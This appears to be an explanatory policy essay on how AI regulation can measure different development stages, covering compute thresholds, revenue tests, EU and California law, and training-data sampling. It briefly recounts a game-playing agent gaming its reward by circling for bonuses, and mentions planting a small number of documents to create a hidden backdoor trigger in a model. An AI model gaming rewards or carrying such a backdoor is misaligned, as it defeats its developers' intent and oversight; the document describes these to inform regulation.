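# Which stages of AI development and deployment regulators can measure and standardise

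## The stages of an AI system's life and the kinds of rule that can be written for them

AI regulation is the body of laws, agency rules and technical standards that govern how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. These are large neural networks that learn from vast collections of text, images and other data and can then do many unrelated tasks, from drafting a letter to writing software. Governments worry that such models could leak private information, discriminate against people, act in ways their developers did not intend, or help someone build a weapon.

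To prevent these harms, regulators can set conditions on the data that goes into a model, the computing power used to train it, the tests a company runs, the company's own use of the model, the terms of release, reporting after release, or the company's internal procedures. Some of these are much easier to measure than others. Regulators can count computing power in standard units, but there is no agreed unit for the harm a model might do.

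### One model from data collection to daily use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides a model's development into data collection, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring after deployment. These steps often overlap, and different companies may carry them out. A better division for writing rules is data collection, training, testing, internal use, release, and operation after release. It separates out testing and a developer's use of its own model, which the survey includes in other steps, because they raise problems of their own.

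To build a new general-purpose model, a developer's engineers gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, then clean, label and filter them with hired data workers. They delete duplicates, strip out harmful material and may remove text that contains dangerous knowledge. Only the developer sees the whole process. A cloud company may store the files but normally has no reason to read them. Customers and regulators learn what the developer chooses or is legally required to publish, and researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* have found disclosure about training data limited and inconsistent.

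Training has two parts. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and picks up general patterns. In post-training, the developer refines the resulting base model with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Customers see none of this, but some developers rent their computing power, and the companies that rent it to them may hold good information about the training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on these companies, argues that they largely already know, without accessing confidential material, whether a job is large-scale training or ordinary use of a finished model, and how much computing it has used. A regulator could ask them for both facts.

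This check misses developers that own their data centres, because there is no cloud provider to ask. It also misses developers that improve their models in post-training, which needs less computing. In distillation, for example, one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have used it to fine-tune highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, and a job that small would hardly show in a cloud provider's usage records.

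Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. The developer picks the tests, sets the conditions and sees every score, including those of versions it abandons. The cloud provider sees that computation is going on. Customers and regulators see only the scores the developer publishes, unless a law or an agreement gives an outside tester access. The developer may also test something different from what people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components. Filters that block harmful requests can make a system safer than the bare model, and software that lets the model plan and use tools can make it more capable, so a test of either the model or the system is only partial evidence about the other.

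A developer can use a model inside the company, for instance to write the company's software, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, public information is especially scarce at this stage. A cloud provider might notice that a model is running, but it could hardly tell staff use from testing. Customers do not know that the model exists, and a regulator knows only if the developer reports it.

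Release takes two main forms. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets customers send requests to it, the developer can log those requests. If it publishes the model's parameters (an "open-weight" release), anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere, and neither the developer nor a regulator who relies on the developer can see what people do with it. Many customers are companies that build products. A firm that runs a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model knows what its users complain about but almost nothing about how the model was trained.

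Once a system is in operation, developers gather feedback, track performance, and update the product by further fine-tuning or by connecting it to databases of recent facts. The product may therefore behave differently a few months after a regulator examines it. Most harm would also occur at this stage. Someone could in principle count it, but the evidence is scattered among users, the firms that serve them, and bystanders who may not know that an AI system was involved.

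### Triggers, obligations and standards

A rule for any of these stages has two parts. The trigger is the condition that decides whether the rule applies to a given model or company, and the obligation is what the developer or user must then do. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump has since rescinded, had both. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the order's reporting provisions covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers of those models had to report on matters such as their training plans and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. The threshold determined who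 had to report and was not meant to measure the quality of a company's security.

A rule can fail because its trigger misses dangerous models or covers harmless ones, or because its obligation makes the right companies do work that protects nobody. *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), by the law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum, treats the trigger and the obligation as separate design problems. It suggests that a regulator deciding whether to regulate at all should ask whether a human doing the same task would face risk regulation, and what the worst result of the AI's failure would be. For a tool that recommends films, the worst may be that customers cancel their subscriptions. For a robotic delivery car, it is a road accident. The regulator then decides separately what the company must do, such as carry out audits, keep records or run adversarial tests. This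 test for the trigger depends on how people use the AI. A compute trigger depends instead on the model, which is an advantage for general-purpose models because nobody knows all their uses at the time of training.

A statute rarely contains all the detail a company needs to comply. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most advanced AI, frames this as a choice of how specific each requirement should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. A parliament can require developers to manage risks adequately, an agency can name the risks, and a standards body can specify the test, the sample size and the form of the record. Standards are voluntary in principle, but the European Union gives some of them legal weight. European standards bodies adopt these "harmonised standards" at the request of the European Commission, and once the EU has cited one in its Official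 Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A measurement can be standardised in this way only if different people can carry out the same procedure and get much the same result. Without such a procedure, each company interprets the general words of the law for itself.

### Design, performance and management-based rules

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer distinguished rules by whether they intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its products and side effects reach the public.

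A design rule requires a firm to use a specific technique or feature (Coglianese and Lazer call such rules "technology-based"). Coglianese and Crum, for example, imagine a rule requiring chatbots to answer any request for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis hotline. A performance rule requires a measured result and lets the firm choose the method. For example, a regulator could require a car's AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other braking system, whatever software it runs on.

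A management-based rule requires a company to plan for, monitor and document its own risks. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a "continuous iterative process" of this kind over the whole life of a high-risk AI system. The company must identify and evaluate foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and watch for new ones once the product is on the market. It must also adopt measures against these risks, but the regulator does not specify which ones.

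Much of AI policy consists of rules that make companies publish information, and these fit none of the three types neatly. Coglianese and Lazer classify them by purpose. If the aim is to inform the public, disclosure is itself the goal, and the regulator can use a design rule, such as a prescribed label, or a performance rule. If the aim is to make managers confront what their company is doing, disclosure is a simple form of management-based regulation. The purpose matters when judging results, because a published safety report that no outsider reads has failed to inform the public but may still have made managers confront what their company is doing.

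Coglianese and Lazer argue that a government that could learn everything at no cost could use any of the three kinds of rule. It could write a perfectly detailed design rule, for example, or set exactly the right penalty for each harm. In practice, the firm usually knows better than the government how to prevent the harm, but it has no motive to spend the money or to share what it knows. The choice of rule therefore depends on what the government can find out at reasonable expense, which Coglianese and Lazer reduce to two conditions.

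One condition is how alike the regulated firms are. Firms count as alike if most of them operate in similar ways at a given moment and their technology stays stable over time. In that case, the government can study the industry once, find a good technique and require every firm to use it. The other condition is whether the government can measure the firms' output, meaning their effects on society. It can use a proxy that is easier to measure, if the proxy correlates well with those effects. It can also calculate output from inputs, as when a regulator works out carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into a process instead of measuring them at the chimney.

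| | Government can measure the harm, or a good proxy for it | Government cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms alike, technology stable | Performance or design rule | Design rule |
| Firms differ, or technology changes | Performance rule | Management-based rule |

In the top left corner, they generally prefer the performance rule because it lets each firm find the cheapest method. In the bottom right corner, they see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules, all other things being equal. They add that the benefits are only potential, since a regulator must still make sure that firms take the public goal seriously when they write their plans and then carry them out.

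Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, argue that the variety of AI already made it hard to regulate, and that general-purpose models worsen the problem because one model can perform so many functions. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, they add that harmful outputs are often too numerous or too hard to define, or are practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. They therefore argue that management-based rules should be the main approach to regulating AI.

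The placement seems right for AI as a whole, but less obviously right for every part of it. A film recommender and a tumour detector have little in common. The frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, are much alike, at least in pre-training, where all of them run enormous numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. But their methods do not meet the other half of the likeness condition, stability over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how earlier gains came mostly from larger training runs, while recent gains have come increasingly from models that reason at length when someone uses them. A design rule from the earlier period would have targeted the wrong source of progress. Measurability varies as well. A tester can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot gives the hotline number, but it takes longer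 to find out whether the chatbot makes its users lonelier. Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions therefore need to be assessed separately for each stage.

### Four questions to ask of any measurement

Their condition about measuring output bundles together several difficulties that come apart in AI. For any quantity that a rule might rely on, at any stage, it helps to ask:

1. Can an outsider observe it?
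2. Can a regulator compare it across companies?
3. Can anyone detect a false report?
4. Does it track harm?

What a regulator can observe depends partly on its legal powers and partly on what is physically possible. With the right powers it can demand a company's test results, but no power will let it observe the private use of a model whose parameters thousands of people have downloaded. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examine whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are feasible for AI. They complain that lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible and computer scientists propose solutions that may be infeasible or illegal. Asking early who could observe the quantity a rule depends on would eliminate some proposals of both kinds.

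To compare AI developers, regulators need a common unit and a common method. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, although companies may disagree about which operations to count. Test scores are often not comparable, because a developer can give its model more time, better tools or more attempts than a rival gave its own. Giving every model the same test under the same conditions removes those advantages, but a company can still falsify its result or score well without reducing harm.

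To catch a false report, a regulator needs evidence that the company does not control. It can repeat the measurement itself, inspect the company, rely on employees who come forward, or ask a third party. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that computing providers keep records and verify what their customers are doing. Where none of these sources is available, the rule depends on the company's honesty and on the penalty for lying, which does little to deter lying if nobody will find out. Even when a company publishes a safety plan that anyone can read, a regulator needs other evidence to check whether staff followed it last month.

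The hardest of the four questions is whether a quantity tracks harm, and answering the other three well does not settle it. For example, regulators could observe, compare and verify the number of employees at every AI company and learn very little about which models are dangerous.

### How a proxy fails

Nearly every AI rule relies on proxies for harm, because harm itself is rare, late or hard to attribute. A proxy may be bad from the start if it has low construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, a developer might test its model on microbiology and report the score as a measure of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. If the real obstacle for that person is laboratory skill, the score measures something else, however carefully the developer ran the test. The score is also a poor measure if the test questions were in the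 training data and the model is repeating answers it has already seen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this contamination as one reason for an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they perform in real use.

Other proxies become less reliable once people are rewarded or punished by them, an effect known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Before a rule attaches consequences to a safety test, a company that does well on it probably has a safer model. Afterwards, the company may find it cheaper to train its model on questions like those in the test than to make it safer. It may also move staff away from risks that nobody measures.

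In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports to China of advanced chips used to train AI, and set technical limits to define which chips needed a licence. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply with the limits and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. These chips were still useful for training advanced models.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes its general name for such failures from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points went with winning. The program scored highest by circling to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire. The researchers had misspecified the reward, and the paper applies the same idea to law. Governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully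 on proxy terms or metrics, so that its effects, once officials and courts have interpreted and enforced it, do not serve its purpose. Such a rule can be overinclusive, catching conduct that its purpose would leave alone, or underinclusive, missing conduct that its purpose would catch.

According to the article, some mismatch is tolerable because a crude rule that people can follow and officials can enforce often does more good than a precise one that nobody can apply. A rule becomes misspecified when the proxy no longer serves its purpose, which can happen even if nobody tries to evade the rule.

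American export controls on supercomputers became outdated in the 1990s. They were meant to keep powerful machines from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons, and they defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. The threshold was 195 in 1991. As ordinary computers got faster and foreign firms sold them, the government raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000. Meanwhile, engineers had learned to link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so anyone with enough uncontrolled machines could match a controlled one. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the controls stayed in force, badly misspecified, for nearly seven years, until a new measure replaced the old one in 2006.

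The article proposes modest remedies. Legislators can write the purpose into the rule, so that courts and officials do not mistake the proxy for the goal. They can require periodic reviews, although agencies often treat these as a formality. Above all, they can let an agency change the proxy quickly, as the Commerce Department did with Nvidia's modified chips. In October 2023 it announced a rule against selling them in China, waived the usual 30-day waiting period, and had the rule in force within a week. It could act that quickly because it had set the limit itself. When a legislature writes the number into a statute and gives no agency the power to revise it, only the legislature can change it.

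## Training compute and company size as tests of who is covered

Most rules for general-purpose models apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) all state that amount in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but uses it as the most suitable measure available for now.

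### Why regulators count arithmetic

In September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of scholars for advice on governing generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to start with a rule's purpose and choose a criterion for who is covered that fits it. For example, a limit on revenue or staff numbers suits a rule meant to spare start-ups, while test results suit one meant to prevent misuse. The report then advises lawmakers to ask when anyone can first know the quantity, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it.

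Training compute has the advantage of being known early. A developer works out how much a training run will need when it budgets for the run, before the model exists. It learns how the model scores on a test for dangerous abilities only after training, and how many people depend on the model only after release. A company that first learns after release that a rule covers it can hardly go back and change how it handled the training data.

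The Commission also wanted a condition that many companies could check cheaply for themselves. It judged that nobody could write a precise list of the tasks a model must perform to count as general-purpose. Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, so the Commission could set one threshold instead of two. A high threshold also affects few companies, because few can buy tens of thousands of specialised chips or rent them for months.

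### Two ways to count

A FLOP is a unit of arithmetic done, and chip makers quote chip speeds in FLOP per second. According to *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, the Commission accepts estimates of training compute based on either the hardware or the model's architecture.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the utilisation and the time. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually deliver, since they spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, at 35% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

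20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This run passes the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations on its 17th day and would need about 165 days to reach California's 10<sup>26</sup>. The main uncertainty in the calculation is utilisation, which only the operator of the chips knows well. At 50% utilisation, the same run would total 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Using the wrong peak speed can also put the estimate out by a factor of about two, because many chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

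The architecture method needs no information about chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model uses roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and roughly four more to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with 600 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, which is again 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A regulator can compare the results of both methods, and a large gap would suggest a mistake or a false entry.

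The formula suits pre-training, but for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters should be counted. The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters. Generating the attempts takes a lot of compute, which the formula leaves out if it counts only the tokens the model learns from.

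A legal compute threshold needs a definition of which computation counts. PPC Land reports that the European Commission counts all computation that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters, including the generation of synthetic training data. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that when a developer makes a smaller version of a model, the Commission also counts the original model's compute, so shrinking a large model does not take it out of the law. California's statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, counts "integer or floating-point operations" in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. These definitions differ slightly, so a developer near a threshold might have to keep two sets of figures.

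### The EU's two thresholds and the American one

The EU has two thresholds, a hundredfold apart. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. It took this number from the typical compute of a model with a billion parameters, the size that a recital of the AI Act mentions. By the formula above, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and a billion parameters imply about 17 trillion training tokens. The Commission changed the threshold to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP after a public consultation. Several of its reference models fell below that, but it accepted this partly because it decided that these models, which came from academic groups and research non-profits, did not represent those the Act should cover.

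A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP purely to transcribe speech meets the criterion because it produces text, but the Commission does not consider it general-purpose because it can do only one thing. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could have a significant impact on the EU market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, and must explain how it estimated the compute. It may contest the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of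 the Act that include the number of parameters, the cost and energy of training, benchmark results, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that these measures fail to identify.

Biden's order set its main threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and required cloud companies to report large computing clusters. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the reporting rule covered clusters with fast networking and a speed above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At 35% utilisation, a cluster at that limit would take about 33 days to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The order was revoked in January 2025, but American bills have often copied the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. California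 put it into SB 53.

### Who could catch a false figure

All these regimes rely on figures that companies report about themselves. Ansari found that none had an independent technical means of checking whether a reported total was accurate or whether a company had disclosed every relevant run. This gap is serious when the company also decides whether the law covers it. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that left this decision to companies. It led to widespread "null compliance", in which a company publishes nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether it broke the rule or fell outside it.

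Computing providers' usage records are the most promising check on training compute, but one provider's records do not show computing that a customer rents from another. Software can also recognise training from signals such as a cluster's power draw and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that did this with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. But the users in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on disguised training.

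Electricity use is a rougher check. BLOOM, an open language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day to train. The 20,000 chips in the example above, at roughly 700 watts each, would use over 90 times as much, before cooling. A utility would notice that much demand but could not tell AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based test would raise a false alarm. Meters built into the chips would be a better check, but according to one estimate he cites, they could take up to four years to develop and four more to install widely.

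The largest developers would still find it hard to lie about their training compute, because their data centres are visible, their suppliers know what they bought, and many employees know how long a run lasted. But a regulator would struggle to prove that a figure near the threshold was false, since an honest error of 40% could change whether the developer is covered.

### How well training compute tracks harm

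A compute trigger is based on the assumptions that more training makes a model more capable and that a more capable model can do more damage. The link between training and capability has weakened. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI computing, estimated that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. A yes-or-no trigger still covers both models if they are well above the threshold. But a company that keeps improving its models without larger training runs will eventually produce dangerous models that are below the threshold.

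Much of the improvement in AI models now comes from reinforcement learning, which the newer legal definitions count, and from computing at the time of use, which they do not. A model in use can reason at length, and it can also produce many answers and select the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that none attaches any duty to this computing, which sometimes costs as much as a small training run. A developer can therefore make a model more capable without crossing any threshold.

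Training is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models falls roughly threefold each year. If that continues, matching a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, in two years. A model trained with that much compute would be far below the threshold in California's definition, and about five weeks later an equally capable model would fall below the EU's threshold too.

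Ansari estimates that training compute for frontier systems doubles about every six months, or quadruples each year. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of models, many of them no longer near the frontier. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10<sup>25</sup> within months.

A fixed compute threshold can therefore be too low for some models and too high for others. Raising it would release ordinary models from duties designed for the most advanced ones, but would also exempt more of the capable models trained with little compute. Which error matters more depends on the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers fear a specific ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as training gets more efficient, because the ability is equally dangerous however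 little compute was used. If they fear the unknown risks of the newest models, the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. The EU's definition of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models, which supports raising its threshold. The case for raising California's is much weaker, because its law is about catastrophic risk.

Bommasani and colleagues note that training compute also takes no account of how a model spreads through the economy, and that models for different kinds of data need vastly different amounts of training. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, makes a legal objection. European law usually tries to be technologically neutral so that it does not go out of date when engineers change their methods, but a FLOP threshold depends on one method of improving models.

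### Filters, updates and other triggers

Few defenders of compute thresholds claim that training compute measures danger. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that, if lawmakers use compute at all, it works best as an easy-to-apply first filter to find developers that may deserve closer scrutiny, and they reject it as the only test. Ansari comes to a similar view.

The defence is good, but it works better for models wrongly included than for models wrongly left out. A later step can release harmless models that the filter catches, but models the filter misses never reach that step. The EU can correct both errors, because a developer can contest its model's classification and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California's definition has no way to include models below its threshold, so a model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is not a "frontier model",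 however capable it is.

Another reply is that regulators can update the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's research centre, propose regular reviews by regulators and expert groups. According to Ansari, they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>. Article 51(3) of the AI Act provides for such changes but has no formula for making them automatically, so each one needs a new political decision.

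The Commission has not yet changed the compute threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to brief EU governments on an update that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision together with a way for companies to rebut the presumption that their models are systemic. Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but the provisions on general-purpose models continue to apply as planned, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

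A capability trigger would fit the purpose of a safety rule better. A law could cover any model that scores above a set level on, say, a test of finding weaknesses in software. Bommasani and colleagues find such triggers promising but doubt that enough of the tests are trustworthy yet. A company would also have to train and test its model before it knew whether the law required testing, so the law would still need a simple filter to decide which models to test.

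Lawmakers could also count users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission's research centre, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. Reach matters most for risks such as bias, where a small flaw does great harm because it affects millions of people. It is a poor guide to the risk of misuse, since one person with the right model might be enough to do great harm. A developer that publishes its model's parameters may also not know how many people use it.

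### Regulating the company instead of the model

In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the companies that develop frontier models rather than the models themselves. A company remains the same legal entity, with the same managers and laboratories, while its products change constantly. Officials can spend a long time arguing about whether an updated version counts as a new model, or whether its total training compute includes the latest round of training.

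Many risks also arise outside any single model. A thief might steal a model because the company's security was weak, or staff might use a powerful system internally that no customer ever sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many co-authors include Ball and Ramakrishnan, makes this case for audits. It argues that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and company governance, so an inspector who tests each model rigorously can still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. A trigger tied to the company would cover all of its frontier work at once, including models below any compute threshold.

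But the argument is more useful for deciding what to inspect than for deciding which companies a law should cover. Company size is at best an indirect sign of danger, and Bommasani and colleagues warn against using ordinary measures of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed that a small organisation can build a very influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount. A general size test could miss such companies but cover a huge manufacturer that has only begun to experiment with AI.

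Companies could also avoid a size test, for example by putting model development in a subsidiary with no income. A company just below the limit has a reason to delay growth or report it late. Lawmakers can prevent some of this by counting affiliates together, but a size test would still miss a dangerous model developed by a small company. This is why the American proposals mostly combine a size test with a compute threshold.

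### Size tests in the states and in Congress

California has two tiers. Any company that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. Lawmakers originally set this limit at $100 million. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), they raised it and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation in order to answer opponents of the bill.

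*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since followed with frameworks modelled on California's. It lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces as it puts its law into practice.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act keeps the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but adds a minimum revenue that a company must meet to count as even an ordinary frontier developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a laboratory with plenty of capital and no sales could then train frontier models and have no duties under the bill. The post says the competing FRONTIER Act avoids this by giving basic duties to every developer above 10<sup>26</sup> and further duties to companies that pass limits on revenue and on AI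 spending.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, initially suggested a threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending, in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*. Its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the company's later draft bill for Congress represents the framework's proposals. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes the bill as an early, private draft, so its size test may differ from the framework's.

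| Rule | Training compute | Company size | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for presumed systemic risk | No size test | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | No size test | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over $500 million revenue, with affiliates, for heavier duties | In force |
| Great American AI Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Minimum revenue for all covered developers | Federal draft |
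| FRONTIER Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Heavier duties from $50 million revenue plus $1 billion AI spending over 36 months; heaviest from $5 billion and $10 billion | House bill |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10<sup>25</sup> | Over $500 million AI revenue, or over $1 billion AI research and development, a year | Proposal |

These differences change which companies the rules cover. Anthropic's test covers a company that trains the 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>-operation model from the earlier example and earns $600 million a year from AI, but California's law does not. California imposes its basic duties on a start-up with no revenue that spends $300 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anthropic's framework exempts that start-up, although its model used nearly four times as much compute as the first company's.

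Regulators can verify revenue more easily than compute, because accountants have long-standing rules for it and auditors and tax authorities already check it. AI-derived revenue is harder to determine. For example, a search company that adds a model to its results page must decide how much of its advertising income to attribute to the model. Research spending is similarly hard to divide when one team works on both AI and other products, but a threshold based on it would cover well-funded laboratories that have no customers. Neither figure tracks harm closely, but both help show which companies can afford to comply and, to some extent, whose products reach many people.

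Money thresholds also go out of date, though more slowly than compute thresholds. Anthropic proposes adjusting the revenue limit for inflation and having a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. In California, changing the definition of a developer requires a new statute, because the Legislature struck out the Attorney General's power to change it.

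## Training data and China's numerical pass marks

Data collection is the earliest stage at which lawmakers can impose requirements on AI developers. The EU mostly asks developers to examine and describe their data. China has a national standard that specifies how many items of training data a company should sample, how many of them may be unlawful, and how many forbidden questions the finished chatbot must refuse to answer.

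### What anyone can count in a data set

A developer can record where each item of training data came from, such as a web address, a company that sold it or a user who typed it into a chatbot. The developer can also measure the volume of data, though two companies may get different token counts for the same text because their software splits words differently.

A developer can estimate the share of unlawful items by having people review a random sample. The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the data set. If 160 of 4,000 sampled items are unlawful, the true share is very likely between 3.4% and 4.6%, whether the data set holds ten million items or ten billion. That range accounts only for sampling error. Reviewers may still disagree about whether a joke counts as discrimination, and they can't tell from a photograph whether the website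 had the right to publish it. An inspector needs contracts and collection records to check licensing.

Measuring how well a data set represents different groups requires a record of which group each item belongs to. Suppose a company has 10,000 skin photographs for testing a cancer detector, and 200 of them show dark skin. The company can easily compare that 2% with the share of dark-skinned patients in the hospitals that will use the detector. But if only 20 of the 200 photographs show cancer, and the detector finds 17 of them, its true success rate on dark skin could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

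Only the developer sees its files, so a false report is hard to detect unless a seller's contracts contradict it or a publisher gets the model to reproduce an article the developer never licensed.

Nobody can yet work out from a data set how a model trained on it will behave. Post-training can make two models with the same pre-training data give opposite answers to the same question. A model may also combine harmless facts from several textbooks into dangerous instructions that appear in none of them. A few documents may affect a model more than their number suggests. For example, an attacker might plant 250 documents among a billion to create a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes the model misbehave. A random sample of 4,000 documents would have about one chance in a thousand of including any of them.

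Measures of training data track harm best when the harm comes from the data itself, as with private medical records, or when the model is built for one narrow task.

### The EU's two approaches

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps diagnose patients. Training and test data for these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must document where the data came from and how they prepared it, look for biases that could harm people's health or fundamental rights, and identify gaps in the data.

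Article 10 sets no numerical thresholds, so it does not settle whether 2% is a large enough share for the cancer detector or 20 cancers a large enough test. A single threshold for all systems would make little sense, because a detector for Marseille needs different photographs from one for rural Finland. European standards bodies were supposed to turn the article's general wording into tests, but they are late, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Until the standards are ready, two honest developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same data. The article is worded like a performance rule but works more like a management-based one, since each company decides what counts as representative and documents its reasons.

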